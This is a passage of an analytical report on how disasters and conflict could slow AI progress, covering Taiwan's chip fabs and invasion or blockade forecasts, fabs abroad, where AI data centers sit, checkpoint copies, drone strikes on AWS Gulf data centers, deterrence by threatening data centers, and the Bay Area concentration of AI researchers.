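An earthquake far beyond the fabs' design limits would wreck buildings and machines, but Taiwan would keep its allies, suppliers and nearly all of its engineers. It would also be unlikely to destroy all of TSMC's fabs, because the main clusters stretch over more than 200 kilometers of coast and shaking weakens with distance. Such an earthquake near Tainan could remove much of the world's supply of 5- and 3-nanometer chips while the fabs in Hsinchu, farther north, needed only inspection and repairs.

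### How likely a blockade or invasion is

Several forecasting sites publish odds of Chinese military action against Taiwan. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks the price of that question on Polymarket, a betting market. By November 2025, 886 people had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) on Metaculus, where forecasters enter probabilities without betting money, and 90 had answered a companion question about a full-scale blockade. Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* collects 19 people's estimates of the chance of an invasion by 2035 if China first renounces force and if it doesn't. In *Forecasted Questions*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months.

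| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion by December 31, 2027 | July 2026 | 13% | 9% |
| Full-scale invasion by 2028 | November 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion by 2035, if China does not renounce force | June 2026 | 41% | 6% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2030 | November 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Full-scale blockade before 2035 | November 2025 | 70% | 12% |
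| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | December 2025 | 1% | 2% |

The last column spreads each probability p evenly over the t years that the forecast covers:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

On this common scale, the forecasts for an invasion range from 5 to 9 percent a year. Metaculus's forecasters thought a blockade was about twice as likely as an invasion. The RAND figure is much lower, even though it includes more kinds of attack. One likely reason is that it covered only the next six months, and large military preparations for an attack that soon would already have been visible. No attack occurred in that period.

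None of these numbers is very reliable. Only $16,400 changed hands in a day on the Polymarket market, and few people answered the questions about a blockade and renouncing force. Still, the numbers are more recent than the odds in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which quoted a 22 percent chance of invasion by the end of 2027 from another site, Manifold. The essay's author thought that figure a bit high and bet against it.

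US officials have also become less worried about the near term. In March 2026 the US intelligence community assessed that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). It also assessed that Chinese officials know a landing would carry a high risk of failure. *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in October, attributes the delay to an anti-corruption campaign that has set back the PLA's readiness and to Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses the island's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, US officials expect the danger to rise.

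Analysts disagree about how much the purges in the PLA matter. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) considers an attack unlikely while so few people run the military command, and notes that the PLA has not adopted the joint training an invasion or blockade would require. But it also says Xi Jinping may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack was infeasible.

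Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Surveying the Experts*, surveyed 79 former US officials and China specialists in December 2025. Only 13 percent thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in the next two years. Forty-one percent thought the risk of a US-China war over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, and 24 percent thought it was lower. Advisers to President Trump quoted in Kapper (2026), *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*, feared that China would move against Taiwan within five years, before the US chip supply chain was ready.

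The forecasts are compatible if the risk is low through 2027 and rises afterwards. They also suggest that a blockade, the event from which Taiwan's fabs could recover fastest, is more likely than an invasion. In a late 2023 survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues, most respondents likewise expected a blockade or a milder "quarantine" before an invasion. But a blockade could turn into a war, so the two risks are not separate.

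### The silicon shield

Taiwan's importance to the chip industry may itself affect the odds of a Chinese attack. Under the "silicon shield" theory, China will not attack because it would lose the chips along with everyone else. Liu's remark supports one version of this theory, that China has no reason to invade for the fabs if it could not run them.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the shield is weakening. US export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so China has less to lose if production stops. The American lead in AI depends on those chips. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was close to a decisive advantage, they could slow American progress by stopping the fabs. They would also have a reason to act soon, because stopping the fabs will do less to slow the United States as TSMC builds plants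 abroad. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

Liu's argument shows that China could not capture a working TSMC, but a country that only wanted to deny the chips to a rival could do so by destroying the fabs. It might not even need to invade. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an early 2026 essay, points out that missiles alone could destroy the fabs.

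Stratechery accepts the danger and proposes restoring the shield by making China depend on Taiwan too. The United States would sell Nvidia chips to China and let Chinese companies such as Huawei order from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. The drawback is that China would get better AI sooner, which is why Dario Amodei of Anthropic called selling it advanced chips "crazy". In early 2026, the US government moved to allow sales of one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200. To the extent that China buys such chips, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument is weaker.

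A more drastic proposal, published in a US Army War College journal in 2021, was to deter China from invading by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if it did. A reply in the next issue objected that the United States would be telling Taiwan, a partner, that it was ready to destroy the industry that makes Taiwan economically important. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times rejected the premise, arguing that China wanted Taiwan long before TSMC made any chips and would still want it without them.

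The Taipei Times makes the stronger argument. Even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to dominate China's decision, and their reasons for caution include a fragile economy and the possibility that Beijing thinks talk of human-level AI is overblown. In October 2026, US officials cited military readiness and an election as their reasons for expecting no early invasion. Chips probably have a modest influence in either direction. This could change if one country seemed about to gain a lasting advantage from AI, which is also when losing the fabs would matter most to the other country.

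### Leading-edge plants outside Taiwan

Four companies have leading-edge plants outside Taiwan or are building them.

| Plant | Generation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometer | volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometer | production due in the second half of 2027 |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, second fab | 3-nanometer | production due in 2028 |
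| Samsung, South Korea | 2-nanometer | volume production since late 2025 |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A, roughly comparable to 2-nanometer | volume production since late 2025 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2-nanometer | prototypes since 2025, volume production due in 2027 |

Samsung is also building a fab in Texas and has an order from Tesla for chips to be made there. Rapidus, a new company backed by the Japanese government, has never made chips in volume. Each company names its own process generations, so two "2-nanometer" processes can differ in speed, power use and yield.

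Arizona matters most for AI because its first fab can already make processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When TSMC announced the project in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. In 2022 it expected the first two fabs to eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The analyst Paul Triolo told Hunter in 2023 that Arizona would have a low single-digit percentage of TSMC's capacity.

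A small share of TSMC's wafers can still be a lot of AI chips. At the lower of the invented defect rates used earlier, a wafer yields 27 flawless dies the size of an H100. At 20,000 wafers a month, one fab would then produce about 6.5 million good dies a year:

20,000 × 12 × 27 = 6.48 million

Nvidia shipped around six million Blackwell dies in the year to October 2025. Its needs have grown since, and Google, AMD and others want AI chips too, but most of Taiwan's advanced wafers still become processors for phones, PCs and other products. The plants abroad could not replace Taiwan's whole output, but if phone and PC makers went without, they could supply a much larger share of the chips the AI industry uses.

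Packaging would be the tighter limit. As of early 2026, according to Stratechery, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC was then seeking permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building one nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Without Taiwan, few plants could package Arizona's wafers. Intel can join dies using its own method at plants in New Mexico and Malaysia, and Samsung can do the same with its method in South Korea, but Nvidia would have to adapt and test its chips for each method.

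Packaging lines are quicker to build than fabs. They need no EUV machines, and TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. But TSMC did this with its own experienced staff, and a competitor starting after a disaster would need longer.

Losing Taiwan would also disrupt part of the memory supply. SK Hynix stacks its HBM in South Korea, but the bottom die of its newest type, HBM4, comes from TSMC. Micron has memory plants in Taiwan. However, Samsung makes its own bottom dies, and manufacturers could continue with older types of HBM.

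### Estimates from 20 months to 15 years

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes the shortest estimate, 20 months to "catch up" with TSMC, but doesn't give the assumptions behind it. Catching up could mean matching TSMC's technology or its volume. A rival might match the technology in 20 months by improving a process it already runs, but it probably couldn't match the volume that soon, because a new fab takes longer than that to build.

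TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says building a fab takes two to three years. The company planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, up from $41 billion the year before, but Wei told investors this would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The two plants TSMC recently opened abroad took about as long as Wei says, or longer, even with help from Taiwanese engineers. The first Kumamoto fab, which uses older technology, went from the start of construction to volume production in a little under three years, and the first Arizona fab took more than three and a half.

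Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a delay of "a handful of years". When a critic objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, one of the pair replied with a list of what would have to happen:

1. Nvidia bids for production capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung finds out how far it can get out of its existing contracts.
3. Engineers from both companies adapt the GPU designs to Samsung's manufacturing rules.
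4. Samsung makes the masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns, and starts production.
5. The engineers fix the early problems with yield.
6. Samsung and others build new fabs for all of TSMC's former customers.

Some of these steps could overlap, but the sixth alone takes two to three years or more. According to the reply, companies might also hesitate to invest while nobody knew whether the war would spread or end.

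Parts of this list have become outdated since 2023. The reply assumed that Nvidia could not outbid Apple, which was then far more profitable. By autumn 2025, Nvidia was earning about $32 billion a quarter and Apple about $27 billion. Nvidia also would not need to redesign chips that TSMC already makes in Arizona, such as Blackwell. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, uses a 3-nanometer process that TSMC does not yet run there, so Nvidia would have to go back a generation, but that is much better than waiting years for a new design.

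Other changes since 2023 make the problem worse. According to the same reply, Nvidia would have no spare capacity to move to if an AI boom had already filled Samsung's fabs. Demand for AI chips now exceeds supply, and Wei calls TSMC's silicon the bottleneck. But some of the obstacles to using other manufacturers are commercial. Stratechery considers Intel "in the ballpark" of TSMC technically and says customers stay away because moving a chip to a new process takes years and might produce a worse product. If Taiwan's output were lost, customers would have to accept that risk, but moving their chips would still take years.

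The longest estimate comes from a 2022 discussion hosted by Jordan Schneider, who writes and podcasts about technology and China. Schneider wrote that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, the world's production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years, and replacing the industry would take trillions of dollars. One guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, put the setback at a decade or more, mainly because of the workforce. New fabs might be ready in a few years, he said, but TSMC keeps its methods secret, and without its engineers others would have to rediscover how to reach a good yield.

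The predicted drop in production is hard to reconcile with the industry's size. Hunter gives Taiwan 30 percent of a $574 billion industry, which leaves about $400 billion, roughly twice the world's chip sales in 2000. Output could fall to the level of the early 2000s only if fabs elsewhere also had to stop for lack of Taiwanese materials and parts. Schneider argued that they depend on these, and HBM4 shows that such links exist. But chipmakers everywhere would look for substitutes, and it seems unlikely that they would still lack them after 15 years. The estimate is easier to defend for the most advanced chips alone.

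Money would be a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2022. TSMC spent about $230 billion on capital investment over the ten years to 2025, and the largest American cloud companies together now invest more than that in a single year. They could pay for new fabs, but the fabs would still take time to build.

The assumption about know-how has also weakened. In 2022 TSMC had never run a leading-edge fab outside Taiwan. In October 2024 the head of its American business said early production in Arizona had a yield about four percentage points higher than comparable fabs in Taiwan. An invasion would not reach some of the engineers who achieved this. Hassan Khan, another of Schneider's guests, expected people who escaped Taiwan to take their expertise to fabs around the world, with some delay. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick caution that Arizona will remain closely tied to Taiwan for years, especially for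 research and packaging. Without Taiwan, the Arizona fab could probably keep making its current chips, but development of new generations would suffer badly.

The supply of EUV machines also limits how quickly Taiwan's chip output could be replaced. If Taiwan lost 150 of them, an invented but plausible number, ASML would need almost four years to replace them at 40 a year, even if it sent none to anyone else. ASML could expand production, but its suppliers would have to expand too. If an earthquake wrecked 40 machines at Tainan, replacing them would take a year of ASML's output. A blockade would leave the machines intact, so this limit would not apply.

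The evidence favors an estimate near the middle one for an invasion that destroys the fabs. AI chip production could resume within one or two years, using existing fabs and hurriedly built packaging lines, but returning to the earlier volume would take perhaps three to six years. These ranges are rough judgments based on construction times and machine supply, and they assume that South Korea, Japan and ASML's suppliers stay out of the war. If fighting also stopped the South Korean plants, Samsung's fabs and most of the world's high-bandwidth memory production would be lost too, and an estimate of a decade or more would be much more plausible.

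## Data centers: where computing power sits and what happens when a region is hit

Losing Taiwan's chip production would cut off most new AI chips but leave the installed ones running. Most installed chips are in the United States, where a disaster at a cluster of data centers would destroy some of them.

### Which countries have the compute

Nobody publishes a complete list of AI data centers, so researchers piece together their own. They usually measure a site by the electric power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

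Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, assembled an inventory of 9,946 data centers of all kinds from operators' web pages, government filings, grid records and other public evidence. Few operators disclose whether a building is used for AI, and only 181 of the records on likely AI sites met the team's standard of proof. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model to recognize the physical features that known AI sites share, such as high power per rack and liquid cooling, and used the resulting rules to find more. They weighted each borderline site by the share of test runs in which it qualified as an AI site, so one that qualified in 60 percent of runs would count as 0.6 of a site. For 2030, the team added companies' disclosed expansion plans and allowed for some projects not being finished.

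By this count, the world had 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, 67 percent of it in the United States. In 2030 it could have 48.5 GW, with 35.3 GW (73 percent) in the United States, 2.5 GW in China and 1.4 GW in the United Kingdom.

The total for 2030 is almost certainly too low. Epoch AI's database tracks 99 AI data centers that can together supply 15.7 GW to their computing equipment. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. If the database covers the same share of power, the world already has about 34 GW, or 70 percent of the 2030 total. Companies have probably not yet announced many of the sites they will open in 2029 and 2030.

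China's figure is the least reliable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips, it gives China 11 percent of that, or 3.3 GW, which is more than Xie and colleagues expect China to have in 2030. Chinese companies keep some of their chips abroad, but China is unlikely to have less capacity in 2030 than in 2026.

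The gap probably comes from a lack of disclosure. Epoch AI finds much of its evidence in building and air-quality permits, which American local governments often put online. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, August 2026) reported that China had three of the roughly 60 large sites in Epoch AI's database. The database later grew to 86 sites, but still listed only three in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low Chinese count to the limits of open sources.

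Correcting for China lowers the US share only slightly. If China had 11 percent of the 2030 total and every other country kept the capacity that Xie and colleagues assigned it, the US share would fall from 73 to 68 percent. Europe 2031 independently forecasts slightly under 70 percent for 2031.

China's share is smaller when measured by computing capacity instead of power. Europe 2031 puts it at about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Chinese site with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,180 per megawatt because its chips are more efficient.

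### The largest states and campuses

No earthquake or storm could hit the whole United States, so the shares of individual states, power grids and campuses matter more.

Northern Virginia is the best-known cluster. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts its share of the world's data-center capacity at roughly 13 percent. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* counts about 250 data centers in Loudoun County alone. Both figures include ordinary cloud computing, which came to the area long before the AI boom. New AI campuses are mostly going elsewhere, partly because getting a grid connection for a data center in Northern Virginia now takes five to seven years. The table combines these figures with shares derived from Xie and colleagues' count and Epoch AI's database.

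| Place | Share of world total | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | about 13% | all data centers |
| Virginia | 13% in 2024, 6% in 2030 | AI-oriented capacity |
| Texas | 14% in 2024, 25% in 2030 | AI-oriented capacity |
| Louisiana | near zero in 2024, 8% in 2030 | AI-oriented capacity |
| Five largest campuses together | about 13% in December 2026 | AI data-center power |
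| Largest campus | about 4% in December 2026 | AI data-center power |

Texas has the largest concentration of planned data centers. The state is more than 1,000 kilometers across, too wide for one hurricane to wreck every campus, but most of the state depends on a single power grid with weak links to its neighbors. During a winter storm in February 2021, the grid's operators cut off power to millions of customers for days. They later said the grid had come within five minutes of a collapse that could have lasted weeks or months.

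The Texas grid has more room for data centers than most. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divided the expected demand from data centers in 2030 by each region's generating capacity. The ratio was below 0.1 in Texas, between 0.2 and 0.3 in Virginia and close to 0.5 in Ireland. Xie and colleagues found that about half of the AI capacity that companies plan to add in Texas by 2030 will have its own generators on site, mostly burning gas. These would help in a grid failure, though perhaps not in a repeat of 2021, when the cold also froze gas wells and pipelines.

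The largest campus in Epoch AI's database is Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. It has about 8 percent of the power that Epoch AI tracks and roughly 4 percent of the world's total, though the global share could be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent because the database's coverage is uncertain. The five largest campuses are in five different states (Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia), so a single natural disaster would be unlikely to destroy two of them.

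The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Epoch AI expects the largest site to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028.

Xie and colleagues expect more concentration than this, with four campuses holding 10.1 GW, or 21 percent of the world's capacity, in 2030. Only one of the four, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, is on Epoch AI's list of the five largest planned sites. Epoch AI includes a project only if construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so the 21 percent may include some capacity that is never built.

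Destroying any one campus would therefore remove a few percent of the world's compute, although the lab that rents it could lose a much larger share of its own compute.

### Checkpoints and copies of the weights

In a training run, thousands of chips process one batch of data after another. For each batch, they calculate how each weight should change, combine their results and update the model. The chips hold the model's current state in memory, which a power cut erases. Labs therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training.

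They use these checkpoints constantly. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models says that a cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips and memory caused many of them. Each time, the run could restart from the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since.

A checkpoint on the same campus is no use if the campus burns down, but sending it elsewhere is easy. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and a checkpoint takes 14 bytes for each, which is typical of a common training method. The file is then 14 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

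14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes. The finished weights, at two bytes per parameter, take less than three minutes. A lab that sent a checkpoint to another region every day would never lose more than a day of training.

Frontier labs do not publish where they keep copies of their model weights, and they have a reason to keep few, since each additional copy could be stolen. To make theft harder, Anthropic began in 2025 to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. But a lab needs a copy wherever it runs a model for users, and the large labs do this in several regions. One regional disaster therefore probably could not erase a model already in wide use. A half-trained or unreleased model is more exposed, because its only copies might be on one campus.

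Even with the checkpoint safe, the lab would still need chips. If a disaster destroyed the 500,000 chips used for a run with 60 days left, and the lab could find only 200,000 elsewhere, the rest of the run would take 150 days, delaying the model by three months. The lab could shorten the delay by diverting chips from its users or its other research.

Serving users is easier to spread out than training. One copy of a large model typically runs on eight to a few dozen chips, so a company can place many copies around the world and send each request to one with room. If a region failed, the company would redirect its users to copies elsewhere. Users might then face slower answers, lower usage limits or refused requests, because there is little spare AI chip capacity. In *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with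 Amazon, says people don't realize how scarce this capacity is.

### Training in several places at once

A lab can also spread a single training run over several sites. Each site trains a complete copy of the model on different data, and after every step the sites combine their changes to the weights. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about five milliseconds, but the volume of data can add much more. A trillion-parameter model produces about two terabytes of changes per step, which would take 1.6 seconds to send at 10 terabits per second and nearly three minutes at 100 gigabits per second.

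Sites with slower connections can exchange their results less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In their experiments, this cut communication by a factor of 500 and the model did about as well.

Frontier labs already train across several data centers. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a run on multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center, which means at least 17,920 chips, or roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers at the same time, but it didn't say how many chips it used or how far apart the data centers were. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network between its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometers apart,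 so that both could work on the same training job. The Atlanta campus alone now has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, so the hardware exists for a far larger run than the one Google documented.

Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s on three continents. Colossus 2 has about 13,000 times as much computing capacity as those chips. Volunteers with scattered chips could not take over a frontier training run, but a large company with several well-connected campuses could probably continue one.

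Spreading a training run across several sites also helps it survive a failure. When a group of chips failed during Gemini 2.5's training, the rest carried on after a pause of tens of seconds, at about 97 percent of the normal speed. Losing a whole site would be more disruptive, but the other sites would still have complete copies of the model, so a run split equally among four sites could in principle continue at three-quarters of its speed.

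### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 war with Iran led to the first major wartime destruction of commercial cloud data centers. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AWS's first account, which Fortune (2026) published on March 3, the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from fire suppression did further damage.

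AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with power, cooling and networking separate from the other zones. Customers who run a service in two zones should be able to lose one without going offline. The UAE region had three zones, and the strikes took out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

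Suppose, for illustration, that each zone in a region has a 1 percent chance of a long outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that two given zones both have one that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If half of each zone's long outages come from events that hit every zone in the region, the chance is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. Using several zones protects well against a burst pipe or a failed transformer, but not against a war that hits all of them.

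In April a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region went offline. An internal memo described by Tom's Hardware gave no date for a return to normal. By the end of the month, AWS had stopped charging customers in both regions and was telling them that repairs would take several months. Iranian state media later claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

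On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes AWS as saying that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". AWS did not say how much data it had lost or how many customers this affected. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they had copied while they still could.

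### What the Gulf strikes mean for AI campuses

The strikes did little to AI itself. Epoch AI describes the damaged sites as non-AI data centers and doubts that the Gulf would ever have had more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. The region's main AI project, Stargate UAE, is a gigawatt-scale campus for OpenAI. It was still under construction when Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy it. In September, the Wall Street Journal article *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI still had not signed a lease there. If companies lose interest in the Gulf, they can send the chips to the United States or elsewhere, although suitable sites with enough power are scarce.

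Customers with a backup in another region recovered, but those who relied on several zones in one region could lose everything. AI labs face the same risk with model weights. Weights are easier to protect than the data of thousands of customers, because a lab has only a few important files and one team can make sure it has copies elsewhere.

An AI company would find it harder to replace lost computing capacity. AWS's customers could move to other regions because ordinary servers were available there, and the Gulf was a small part of AWS's business. A lab that lost its main campus would need hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and nearly all AI chips are already in use.

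An AI campus also lacks some of the separation that AWS built into its regions. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the buildings of a single AI data center are less than 10 kilometers apart, and they often share a power supply. A large disaster could disable all of them.

Rebuilding would be expensive but manageable. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, replacing Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, companies have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in less than two years. A rebuilt campus would also need new chips, but the fabs would still be working and the owner could outbid other buyers for them.

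Bahrain is a poor guide to how long repairs would take in peacetime. AWS had not restored its Bahrain region more than six months after the first strikes, but its staff were working in a country still under attack. If a tornado hit a data center in Indiana, crews could start clearing the site within days. Repair conditions during a war on the American mainland would be more like those in the Gulf, but such a war would also threaten far more than data centers.

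### Outages that destroyed nothing

Most regional failures do no lasting damage. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused six short voltage drops within 82 seconds, as automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line. Many data centers had protective systems that switched to backup power after three drops in a minute. About 60 data centers disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously, removing 1,500 MW of demand. The computers kept running on backup power, and operators reconnected the sites by hand over the next few hours.

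The greater danger was to the grid, which suddenly had more power than it could use. Operators brought the voltage back under control, but a larger drop in demand could start a wider blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, warned that the risk would grow as data centers grew. Colossus 2 alone, including its cooling, can now draw about as much power as those 60 sites did together.

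A software fault can also disable a region. On October 20, 2025, two automated programs at AWS's Northern Virginia region interfered with each other and deleted the internet address of a database service called DynamoDB. Other services that depended on DynamoDB could not connect to it and failed. Running a service in several of the region's zones did not protect it, because all the zones shared the faulty software. Snapchat, Roblox, Signal and the AI search company Perplexity were among those affected, and some services outside the United States failed because they relied on functions in Virginia. AWS fixed the original fault in about three hours but took around 15 to restore normal service.

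Each of these events affected one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, and each was over within a day. Outages like these can embarrass a lab or interrupt a training run, but they barely slow AI progress. A grid collapse lasting weeks would be more serious, since backup generators need regular fuel deliveries, but the chips would still be there when power returned.

### Threats to data centers as a form of deterrence

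An attacker might also destroy data centers to slow a rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to build AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centers. Knowing this, no country would try to race ahead. The three think the great powers are already in roughly this situation. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on which kinds of AI project would provoke a response, and to build data centers away from cities.

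Critics doubt that the threat would work as well as a nuclear one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question whether a country could be confident of stopping a rival's program, and warn that an attack could escalate into a larger war. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments might not see a breakthrough coming, and could then attack over a false alarm or act too late.

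The geography of compute gives the critics some support. The five largest campuses, each in a different state, have only about 13 percent of the world's AI capacity. Destroying most American AI computing power would take a major war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that an attacker would only have to stop the leading project, which may depend on one or two campuses. That is reasonable, and an earthquake, unlike a deliberate attack, would hit the most important campus only by chance. But a lab with copies of its weights in other regions could resume on other chips, as long as its researchers were still able to work.

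## The San Francisco Bay Area: labs, researchers and earthquake risk

Many of the people who know how to train new AI models work around San Francisco Bay, where several active earthquake faults run through or near the cities. Labs could not replace these people as easily as a model's weights, which they can copy to another continent in minutes.

### Where the labs and their staff are

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Meta's are in Menlo Park and Google's in Mountain View, both within about 60 kilometers of the city. Google DeepMind, which trains Google's models, has its headquarters in London but a large research office in Mountain View. SpaceXAI belongs to a company based in Texas, though its AI team developed in Palo Alto. The main exceptions to this concentration are the labs in China and France. The chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom also have their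 headquarters in the Bay Area.

Public counts of lab staff by city are patchy. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees worldwide on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's known offices abroad are small for a company with several thousand employees. Its UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* puts its Irish staff at more than 120 in October 2026. OpenAI also has offices in New York and other American cities, so these figures are not enough to calculate the Bay Area's exact share of its staff, but it is probably well over half.

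Both companies are growing abroad. *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to hire 450 people in Ireland. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are taking record amounts of office space in London. The new staff's roles matter, however, because a lab could employ a thousand people in sales, support and product development in Europe without anyone there who has managed a large training run.

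Figures for the whole American AI workforce measure something much broader.

| What the figure counts | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US job postings that involve AI, Bay Area | 2025 | 13% |
| US AI papers, patents and companies, Bay Area | 2021 | about 25% |
| AI companies' demand for US office space, one San Francisco district | 2026 | about 25% |

The first figure comes from *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), a comparison of 195 metropolitan areas by Brookings, a Washington think tank. The second comes from *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between*, which summarizes an earlier Brookings report. The third comes from *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) and measures how much office space companies want to rent, not how many people work there.

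Job postings probably understate how much the frontier labs cluster, because they also include jobs like setting up a chatbot for a bank in Ohio. CBRE's *Which markets have the most tech talent specializing in artificial intelligence* counted 517,000 technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada in mid-2025. Anthropic's entire staff would be about 1 percent of that, and very few of the 517,000 could replace someone who trains frontier models.

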